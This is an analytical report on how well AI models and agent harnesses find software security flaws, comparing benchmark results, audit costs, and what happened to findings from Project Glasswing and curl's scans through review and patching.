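| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | 121.0 | 15.0% | $105 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 105.5 | 10.6% | $12 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | mini-SWE-agent | 96.0 | 8.8% | $36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.0 | 5.9% | $83 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | OpenCode | 93.5 | 16.8% | $5 |
| Composer-2.5 | Cursor | 91.5 | 11.2% | $20 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 86.5 | 6.5% | $108 |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 83.0 | 13.9% | $90 |
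| Grok 4.6 | Cursor | 80.0 | 8.6% | $122 |
| Kimi K2.6 | mini-SWE-agent | 77.0 | 22.9% | $94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 76.5 | 15.8% | $103 |
| GLM-5.1 | mini-SWE-agent | 71.5 | 28.4% | $71 |
| Minimax-M3 | mini-SWE-agent | 69.5 | 34.5% | $19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 | mini-SWE-agent | 69.0 | 26.3% | $71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 65.0 | 20.3% | $66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 58.0 | 30.1% | $6 |
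| Muse Glimmer 30B | mini-SWE-agent | 55.5 | 20.7% | $13 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | mini-SWE-agent | 54.0 | 33.9% | $37 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | mini-SWE-agent | 50.0 | 5.5% | $25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 49.5 | 12.0% | $58 |
| Inkling | mini-SWE-agent | 49.5 | 27.2% | $29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 46.5 | 12.8% | $135 |
| Gemma 4 31B | mini-SWE-agent | 21.0 | 20.8% | $0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | mini-SWE-agent | 11.5 | 34.0% | $4 |

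The fairest comparison is among the 15 models that ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a model run commands in a loop. The best model found more than ten times as many flaws as the worst. Without the two weakest models, the best found 2.6 times as many as the worst. That is close to the largest gain from a better prompt in the same study, which was 2.3-fold for GLM-5.1.

The two runs of each configuration often differed by ten flaws or more. The 24 pairs of runs suggest that a gap between two averages could easily be luck unless it is about 20 flaws or more. GLM-5.3 is clearly ahead of GPT-5.5, for example, but the configurations in places two to seven could easily change order if the runs were repeated.

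The cost of a run only weakly predicts how many flaws it finds. The rank correlation between cost and flaws found across configurations is about 0.27, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost the most and ranked 22nd in flaws found. Luna found at least as many flaws as Sol at a seventh of the cost. Cost depends on both the price of tokens and how many an agent uses, and an agent can use many tokens without finding more flaws.

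General capability is also a poor predictor of how many flaws a model finds. Opus 4.8 found fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and Gemma 4 31B found less than a quarter as many as Qwen 3.8, which is slightly smaller. One reason is that models differ in what they report. Opus 5 found 76.5 security flaws and 137.5 ordinary bugs per run, which puts it third if both count. Luna found only 47.5 ordinary bugs. GPT-5.5 found 34.5 fewer security flaws than GLM-5.3 but almost as many critical or high-severity ones (54 against 57). But the models rated severity themselves, and maintainers usually thought the ratings were too high.

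A strict self-check can also lower a model's count.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, since most of the big developers' models ran in different agent programs. Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that each row describes a model and its program together. Reasoning effort also varied. Opus 4.8 found 35 flaws in its first run, at high effort, and 64 in its second, at the agent program's default, which was maximum effort. Opus 4.6 went from 68 to 62 with the same change, so the extra effort may not explain Opus 4.8's increase.

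### Semgrep's ranking

Semgrep ranked models on the same benchmark of access-control flaws (IDORs) that it had used to test Sol in three harnesses. All the models in the table except Mythos ran with a standard prompt in a minimal harness. The last column repeats the DeepSec results for the models that appear in both studies.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Flaws per run in DeepSec |
|---|---|---|---|
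| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% | 105.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 24.7% | 95.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.3% | 24.4% | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% | |
| Grok 4.6 | 76.7% | 20.0% | 80.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% | 49.5 |
| Mythos (in Claude Security) | 80.0% | 13.9% | |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.3% | 11.7% | 121.0 |
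| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | 58.0 |

Mythos found 20 of the 144 real flaws. Semgrep ranks it fifth of 17 configurations on precision and 15th on recall, although the published tables list only 16. Mythos did much better on OSS-Fuzz, and its poor result here may partly reflect the harness, because Semgrep could run it only inside Claude Security, which isn't designed specifically for IDORs. Semgrep also used a language model to match Mythos's reports to the labels, but a fixed rule to match the other configurations' reports. It doesn't say which version of Mythos it tested.

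The most useful comparison is with Opus 4.8, which had 12.2% recall in Claude Security in June. Replacing it with Mythos therefore seems to have added only two or three flaws, and the change in scoring could explain those. Claude Security may have kept both models from finding more, for example by not directing them to the relevant pages. The result is weak evidence of what Mythos would find in a harness designed for IDORs.

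Eight models appear in both the DeepSec and Semgrep studies. Six keep almost the same order, but GLM-5.3 falls from first in DeepSec to seventh in Semgrep, and Opus 5 rises from sixth to first. DeepSec gives an agent the files to examine, whereas in Semgrep's minimal harness the model has to explore the repository by itself. GLM-5.3 may have trouble choosing which files to open, even if it judges code well. It may also just be weak at finding IDORs, which make up only a small part of the flaws in the DeepSec study. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

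Small gaps in Semgrep's ranking mean little, because the recalls of three variants of Grok 4.6 (17.4%, 20.0% and 23.5%) differ as much as those of several different models in the table.

In the minimal harness, recall varied 5.7-fold across models, from DeepSeek V4 Flash to Opus 5. Semgrep concludes that the harness is "a bigger lever than the model" because Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across harnesses. The difference between 5.7 and 6.5 is too small to support a general rule, and Semgrep has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells a harness.

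### Changing the model and the agent program separately

*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three models and three agent programs. Each agent got a repository and the title and description of a published vulnerability in it. The agent had to locate, to within five lines, where outside data enters the program and where the harm occurs. It could read and search the code but not run it.

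The hard set consists of 31 vulnerabilities whose path from entry to harm has at least nine steps. Ji and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Agent program | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 of 31 | 4 of 31 | 4 of 31 |
| OpenHands | 7 of 31 | 2 of 31 | 5 of 31 |
| MiniSWE | 5 of 31 | 5 of 31 | 5 of 31 |

Only five vulnerabilities separate the best combination (22.6%) from the worst (6.5%). Two equally good agents would differ by that much about one time in seven, and a chance gap of this size is even more likely when it is the widest among nine combinations. The three harnesses found totals of 11, 14 and 15 vulnerabilities across all models, while the three models found 15, 11 and 14 across all harnesses, so the experiment can't show whether the model or the harness matters more. GLM-5.2 scored low in OpenHands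 partly because it often returned nothing usable. That combination produced 18 of the 39 such failures.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, found much larger differences on a task that is only part of an audit. The agent gets the source code of a C or C++ program and one branch, a point where the program can go either way. It has to write an input that makes the program take the chosen path. In one version of the test, the agent can ask how close its latest input came. In the other it gets no feedback. There are 60 tasks, and each model made one attempt at each:

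| Model | Claude Code, no feedback | Claude Code, feedback | Terminus 2, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% |

Five models ran in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, another general-purpose agent program. They averaged 33% in Claude Code and 7% in Terminus 2, so the choice of program mattered more here than the choice among those models. Programs made by a model's own developer didn't match Claude Code either. Kimi K2.6 scored 16.7% in Kimi Code, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% in Qwen Coder.

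Making more tool calls didn't explain the differences in results. Kimi K2.6 did better in Kimi Code, where it made a median of 68 tool calls per task, than in Terminus 2, where it made 242.5.

Shi and colleagues also varied how much GLM-5.1 reasoned before acting. With feedback, it passed 25.0% of the tasks at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. The difference between low and high effort was eight tasks, which could be due to chance. High effort brought GLM-5.1 close to GLM-5.2 at its default setting, so a model's higher ranking may partly reflect a higher effort setting. Without feedback, medium effort did worst, at 3.3%, compared with 6.7% at low and 18.3% at high.

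### What the model has to supply

A harness can open the right files for a model, but the model still has to follow the data through them. Ji and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 at four sizes in Claude Code. The versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters found vulnerabilities only in the easy set, where the data's path has at most seven steps. The 9-billion version found 7 of 110 easy cases and 1 of 31 medium ones, but no hard ones. The 27-billion version found 4 of the 31 hard ones, as many as any of the three newer models found in Claude Code. However, the 4-billion version did better than the 9-billion one on the easy set.

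The newer models also struggled when Ji and colleagues gave them both ends of the path and asked only for the steps between them. They recovered 31–54% of the correct steps, and at least 73% of the steps they listed didn't match the reference path. A call graph could show a model which functions connect, but the model would still have to determine which of those connections carry the dangerous data.

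Testing a suspected flaw is also hard for the model. For example, an agent building the FFmpeg video with 65,536 slices has to make it pass the decoder's other checks to reach the faulty line. In SWE-Test, agents with feedback reached the right function in 75% of attempts but took the required branch in fewer than half of those. Feedback helped weaker models most. It raised GLM-5.1 from 1 success to 14, but Qwen3.8-Max only from 30 to 33. A harness that measures progress can therefore make up for some weak reasoning, but Qwen3.8-Max without feedback still beat every other model with feedback.

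A longer test with five models shows a similar gap on real bugs. Each model worked for 12 hours on each of 11 programs, starting with inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours. Shi and colleagues measured how much of the code that the fuzzer hadn't reached each model managed to run:

| Model | Share of remaining code reached | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 31% | 7 |
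| Kimi K2.6 | 30% | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25% | 0 |

The models reached similar amounts of new code, but some found several bugs there and one found none. With so few bugs, the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the result fits the Windows experiment, in which inspecting more functions didn't mean finding more flaws.

The third skill is recognising safe code. The DeepSec study has four pairs of older and newer models from the same developer, all in mini-SWE-agent:

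| Older and newer model | Confirmed security flaws | False-report rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 → GLM-5.3 | 71.5 → 121.0 | 28.4% → 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max → Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 54.0 → 96.0 | 33.9% → 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 → Kimi K3 | 77.0 → 83.0 | 22.9% → 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 → 0813 | 69.0 → 50.0 | 26.3% → 5.5% |

The false-report rate fell in all four pairs, but the number of flaws found clearly rose in only two. The newer DeepSeek version also had a much shorter final list of reports, so it may just have been more cautious. But the newer GLM and Qwen models found many more flaws and were wrong less often, which greater caution can't explain. The GLM and Qwen pairs are the study's best evidence that a newer model can improve an audit without a change to the harness. They aren't perfectly controlled, because the Qwen models belong to different product lines and Qwen 3.8 used a different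 method for tool calls in each of its two runs.

### Memory and missing credit

Benchmarks built from published vulnerabilities can reward memory. A model's training data may include the advisory, the discussion and the fix, so the model may recognise the flaw instead of finding it. This can distort comparisons between models in particular, because a newer model has usually trained on more recent data, and its advantage on last year's vulnerabilities may come partly from that data.

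The size of the effect is hard to measure. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that solutions to about 14% of the tasks in an older set of hacking exercises leaked into one model's training data. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score on a benchmark for exploiting flaws fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The rebuilt tasks may also be harder, so memorization may explain only some of the drop.

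Researchers have several ways to reduce the risk that a model has memorised the flaws it is tested on. Ji and colleagues chose vulnerabilities published after the models' training data ended, which works until developers train the next models. Shi and colleagues ask for inputs that nobody has published. Galea Curmi and Wilde used flaws that weren't public, though the models had probably seen the code itself. Carlini and colleagues prefer flaws that nobody knew about, since a model can't have memorised them.

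Many benchmarks also give credit for only one known flaw. CyberGym, for example, asks an agent to reproduce a particular vulnerability. If a project has 40 flaws and the benchmark lists one, a model that finds 20 of the others scores zero, while a model that finds only the listed one gets full marks. Some of this luck averages out across many projects, but a bias remains because the listed flaws are ones that people or older tools found. A model gets no credit for being unusually good at finding the flaws they missed.

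Counting every confirmed flaw, as the DeepSec study does, avoids this bias. But this method requires someone to check all the reports, and a flaw that every model missed doesn't lower any model's score.

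## What does an audit cost, and how much of its output is confirmed and fixed?

Someone has to check the flaws an audit reports, and this often costs more than running the model. Most published costs cover the search but leave out the checking, so they don't show what a confirmed flaw costs. Fixing the flaws takes still more work, much of it done by volunteers.

### Published costs

The published figures range from a cent per flaw to $20,000 for a search of one operating system:

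| Audit | Source | Cost | What the cost covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD with Mythos Preview | Carlini and colleagues | Under $20,000 | About 1,000 runs | The SACK bug and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg with Mythos Preview | Carlini and colleagues | About $10,000 | Several hundred runs | Several important flaws, three of them fixed in version 8.1 |
| Nine projects with Revelio | *Revelio* | About $300 ($18 to $46 per project) | About 24,000 model calls | 14 security issues that the team confirmed by hand |
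| FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels with nano-analyzer | Fort | Under $100 | Both scans and all the benchmark tests | Some confirmed FreeBSD bugs, total not published |
| The gateway codebase with DeepSec | Galea Curmi and Wilde | $0.01 to $2.90 per confirmed security flaw | Two runs with each of 24 configurations | 11.5 to 121 flaws per run |

The audits' costs per flaw are not directly comparable, because some flaws were harder to find and confirm than others. Revelio cost about $21 per confirmed issue, roughly seven times the cost per flaw of the most expensive DeepSec configuration. But Revelio searched software that OSS-Fuzz had been testing, in several cases for years, and had to trigger each flaw. The gateway that DeepSec searched had nearly two security flaws for every file DeepSec selected, so each one was cheap to find.

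In the DeepSec figures, Galea Curmi and Wilde also divide the cost of two runs by the sum of the flaws found in each, so a flaw found in both runs counts twice. By this method, GLM-5.3 cost $0.87 per flaw, but its two runs cost about $210 and found 160 different flaws, which is about $1.30 each. The cost of one configuration, GLM-5.3-Flash, is an estimate based on later list prices, because the researchers tested it for free before its launch.

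Fort lists GPT-5.4 nano as about 100 times cheaper than Mythos Preview, but this assumes that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, a figure Fort labels speculative.

The most misleading figure is the under $50 cost of the single run that found the OpenBSD bug. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. The agents started from different files, so someone who already knew the right file might find the bug for $50, but Anthropic had to pay for the other runs too.

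Even $20,000 wouldn't guarantee finding the bug again. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, a thousand runs would still miss it 37% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would take about 3,000 runs, or up to $60,000. These odds are rough because they are based on one success. The same runs also produced several dozen other findings, so it would be unfair to count the whole $20,000 as the cost of one bug. If there were 40 other findings, the average cost was under $500 per finding, before anyone had reviewed them.

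### The cost of a confirmed finding

A fairer measure includes the cost of reviewing every candidate, whether or not it turns out to be real:

cost per confirmed finding = (compute + candidates × review cost) ÷ confirmed findings

Suppose a scan uses $300 of compute and produces 40 candidates, 10 of them real, and each candidate costs $100 to review. For another $50, the operator could run a filter that leaves 15 candidates, 9 of them real.

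| Illustrative inputs | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $300 | $350 |
| Candidates to review | 40 | 15 |
| Cost of review | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| Total cost | $4,300 | $1,850 |
| Confirmed findings | 10 | 9 |
| Cost per confirmed finding | $430 | About $206 |

The filter halves the cost per finding, whereas free compute would have reduced it only from $430 to $400. But the filter also discards one real flaw, and the operator would have to spend another $2,450 to recover it by reviewing everything. That expense is worthwhile if the flaw lets strangers take over a bank's servers, but not if it causes a crash that nobody will ever trigger.

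Review costs also change the ranking of the DeepSec configurations. The table below adds an illustrative $100 for each report that a person would have to read, using each model's false-report rate:

| Model | Compute per confirmed flaw | False-report rate | Compute and review per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.01 | 20.8% | $126 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.11 | 10.6% | $112 |
| MiniMax-M3 | $0.28 | 34.5% | $153 |
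| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.87 | 5.9% | $107 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $2.90 | 12.8% | $118 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash costs 290 times as much as Gemma in compute, but it is slightly cheaper once the cost of human review is included. Across all 24 configurations, the combined cost would range only from about $106 to $153. This calculation assumes that rejecting a false report takes as long as confirming a real one. It also ignores how many flaws each model finds, and Gemma finds very few. The model's price matters much more where a sanitizer can check candidates at almost no cost.

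Compute can be a small part of an audit's cost. Running the models for Fort's kernel scans cost under $100, but if each review cost $100, reviewing the 30 to 40 FreeBSD candidates that Fort checked would add $3,000 to $4,000.

### Project Glasswing, from candidate to fix

The largest public record of what happens after a search comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give about 50 partner organisations access to Mythos Preview, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts from that search on a dashboard, last updated on 2 November:

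| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 23,019 candidates in the May figures came from more than 1,000 projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* incorrectly attributes them all to 281 projects. That was the number of projects that had received reports, according to the dashboard text quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). By November, 680 projects had received reports.

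Review is the first bottleneck. In the 164 days between the two counts, the list of candidates grew by about 91 a day, while the outside firms reviewed about 27 a day. At that rate, they would need more than three years to review the remaining 31,590, even if Anthropic stopped searching. The firms reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity and, if it is real, write a report for the maintainers. Before sending a report, Anthropic and the firms also check whether somebody has already fixed the flaw.

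Fixing the flaws is the second bottleneck. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers get before Anthropic publishes the details. Some projects fix flaws without an advisory, so the count misses some patches. Maintainers also had too much to do already, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first of these reasons is now much weaker. Even if all 629 patches recorded by November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still be unpatched more than five months later. Some of the 1,596 may have been duplicates, and the patch count is probably still too low, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap. Maintainers had also acknowledged a smaller share of reports by November (71%) than by May (91%).

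Maintainers seem to fix the serious flaws first. By 22 May, they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%), but only about 22 of the other 1,066 (2%).

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes. VulnCheck, an outside company that sells security products, took this figure from a ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. The ledger names a flaw only after its disclosure period ends, so it probably leaves out many of the fixes that the dashboard counts. VulnCheck found that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. Over the same two months, the dashboard's total rose by 208, from the 421 that VulnCheck had noted in September.

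VulnCheck's more damaging finding is that the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in those two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that many flaws Anthropic had reported duplicated others on its own list. Anthropic stopped counting these duplicates, which is one reason the November total of reports was lower than October's. Maintainers had therefore received many reports that a better step for merging duplicates would have removed.

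A long backlog also wastes work, because other people can find the same flaws while those flaws wait to be reported. VulnCheck identified 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

VulnCheck also keeps a list of CVEs credited to Anthropic, drawn from CVE records, advisories and changes to the Linux kernel. By November the list had 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and VulnCheck knew of attackers using two of them. The dashboard lists 230 CVE records, partly because the two lists use different sources. The number of CVEs also doesn't equal the number of flaws. FreeBSD's records include two CVEs for a single Anthropic finding, and some projects fix flaws without issuing a CVE.

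Other Glasswing results are harder to check. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws. That is over three times the number of open-source candidates, so most of them must be in other software, presumably the partners' own. The dashboard doesn't track those flaws, and outsiders can't tell how many have been fixed.

Schneier (2026) had already complained about secrecy in June, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data seemed "fishy" and objecting to having to take Anthropic's word for it. The ledger partly addresses this objection by publishing a hash for each finding, a short code calculated from the full report. Once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. This prevents Anthropic from inventing or rewriting findings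 afterwards, but it doesn't show that a finding is valid.

### Whether the reviewed findings were typical

If 90.8% of all 23,019 candidates from May were real, Anthropic had found almost 21,000 flaws. But Echo, a software supply chain company, warned that the 1,900 reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample, according to Help Net Security.

Anthropic's figures support the warning. Mythos Preview had rated 1,752 of the reviewed candidates (about 92%) as high or critical, compared with only 27% of all candidates. By subtraction, people had reviewed only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 lower-rated candidates. About 140 of those 150 were real, so there is no sign that lower-rated candidates were less likely to be real, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose those 150.

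The choice of sample also affects Anthropic's projection for serious flaws. Of the 1,752 reviewed candidates, 1,094 (62.4%) were real and kept a high or critical rating. Applying that rate to all 6,202 candidates initially rated high or critical gives nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even if the unreviewed candidates were only half as likely to be confirmed as serious, the total would still be about 2,500.

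Anthropic's "true positive rate" counts duplicates of known flaws as real findings, along with bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because outsiders can't normally reach the code. Security firms hired by Anthropic, rather than the maintainers, decide which findings are real. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can be wrong and calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure.

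Severity ratings are less reliable than the findings themselves. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. In the larger May sample, only 69% of the real flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical stayed in that range. This test should have been easier, because a flaw could move from critical to high and still count as staying in range.

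Help Net Security describes 27 flaws that had received CVEs by May. Maintainers and independent scorers rated 13 of them as less severe than Mythos Preview had, and one as more severe. Of the eight flaws that Mythos Preview had rated critical, only one kept that rating.

One of the overstated flaws was in Temporal, a system that runs multi-step jobs for several groups of users on the same server. Mythos Preview described an attacker taking control of other groups' jobs and rated the flaw critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 on a ten-point scale. An attacker would first need a privileged internal credential and could affect only jobs they knew about. A harness could supply facts like these in its project notes, but only if someone knows to include them.

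### What happened at curl

The maintainers of curl judge AI reports in public, so readers can see what happens to individual findings. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the project's first scan with Mythos Preview, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team, which includes its founder, Stenberg, spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug.

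In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free, opt-in service that periodically scans an open-source project and sends the reports to its maintainers without waiting for Anthropic's review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's models had by then found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for established, security-critical projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

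Skipping the queue doesn't remove the cost of review. The maintainers pay it instead of Anthropic.

curl joined at the end of October and received its first results on 5 November. They consisted of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low and one medium, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Reports |
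|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards. It recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The confirmation rate depends heavily on whether all real problems count or only vulnerabilities. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11% described a vulnerability. The scan itself was free. If we assume, for illustration, that each report cost $100 to review, curl would have paid about $110 per real problem and $900 per vulnerability.

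VulnCheck cites curl's early verdicts as a reason to doubt Anthropic's rate. That is fair if "true positive" means a vulnerability, but most of the reports that curl rejected as vulnerabilities still described real bugs. The dashboard's 94.2% comes from findings that outside firms had reviewed, and they had not reviewed these 45. curl had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Even so, Stenberg thinks the scanner labels too many bugs as vulnerabilities. About 80% of its reports were ordinary bugs, compared with an average of 43% for vulnerability reports to curl earlier in the year.

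The 45 reports created a lot of work for the curl team, so Stenberg filed them as separate issues over several days to soften the impact. The reports were much too long, and although many included a suggested patch, people usually had to write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

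The same scanner had already helped find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which Stenberg credits to Luna Tong of Anthropic. After certain failed uploads, curl kept using the record of the transfer after the application had released its memory. A malicious server could then place its own data there and possibly run commands on the user's computer. The attack would be very hard to carry out, so curl rated the flaw high instead of critical. Stenberg highly praised the report, which included a complete environment for reproducing the problem. A project that stopped reading such reports because most are trivial could miss a serious flaw like this one.

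An audit can also return an empty report when flaws remain. In August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find no more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had returned an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that AISLE then ran its own system. By the next day, Stenberg had counted 29 reports from AISLE, and its discoveries led to six CVEs. Fort has a commercial interest in that comparison.

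curl's own account, *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026), credits AISLE with 35 published CVEs over about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. AISLE's staff had also written several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg praises both the accuracy of the findings and the skilled people behind them, so the results can't be credited to the harness and its models alone. AISLE hasn't published what its engineers' roughly one year of work on curl cost, so the number of CVEs doesn't show how its costs compare with Anthropic's.

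### How curl handles the volume

Stenberg writes that reports of made-up flaws, once curl's main problem, have practically disappeared since spring 2026. The project now receives a large number of mostly accurate reports, and every one of the hundreds submitted over a few months involved AI. They usually include a good proof of concept, which used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw. But they are hundreds of lines long and often repetitive, so each one takes a long time to read.

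Many reports to curl describe strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. The maintainers considered dismissing all low-severity flaws, but if they refused to issue a CVE for a genuine vulnerability, someone else could issue one through the CVE system's appeals process.

Since 26 October, the maintainers have therefore required people to submit flaws of low or medium severity as public issues. Only high and critical ones stay private until they are fixed. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions have been below high severity, so the change opens most of the work to volunteers. It also gives attackers more time to use such a flaw before users receive the fix, which Stenberg calls unfortunate but sees no way to avoid.

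Publishing a fix can bring more reports, because researchers give it to their models and ask whether it is incomplete or whether a similar mistake remains nearby. Big Sleep ran the same kind of search for variants on SQLite. Stenberg hopes that working in public will lead people to run these searches before a release instead of after it.

### Who fixes the flaws

Fixing goes much faster when an organisation audits its own software. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Maintainers of the open-source projects to which Anthropic sent reports had fixed a total of 97 flaws by 22 May. Mozilla ran the search on its own testing systems, could reproduce each crash and had people who could fix the code. A volunteer maintainer who receives an outside report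 may have to reproduce and fix the flaw alone.

In the three weeks after Claude Security launched, Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with help from Opus 4.7, according to the company. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, had found 2,000 bugs by May, 400 of them rated high or critical, and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Outsiders can't examine the individual findings behind Cloudflare's results or those of the other partners.

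After AISLE reported the missing NFS fix on a public mailing list, the FreeBSD maintainer prepared to commit it with AISLE listed as its author. For the 26-year-old networking bug, AISLE sent FreeBSD's security team its test and an analysis of the cause, but the team still asked for reproducers and patch details before deciding how serious the bug was. Whether an attacker could exploit it seemed to depend on how a system was configured.

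Anthropic's dashboard also lists one CVE in OpenSSL and two in the Linux kernel. All three are use-after-free errors. The OpenSSL flaw is in a function that verifies signed messages, and each Linux flaw could let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. These are confirmed flaws in some of the world's most heavily tested software. But a list of CVEs leaves out the reports that maintainers rejected, so it can't show the scanner's precision or how much time maintainers spent on its reports.

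Maintainers may soon have less time to respond. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws from January 2027. Its current policy allows 90 days. In May, such flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. At that rate, a maintainer who received three at once and fixed them one after another would miss the new deadline.
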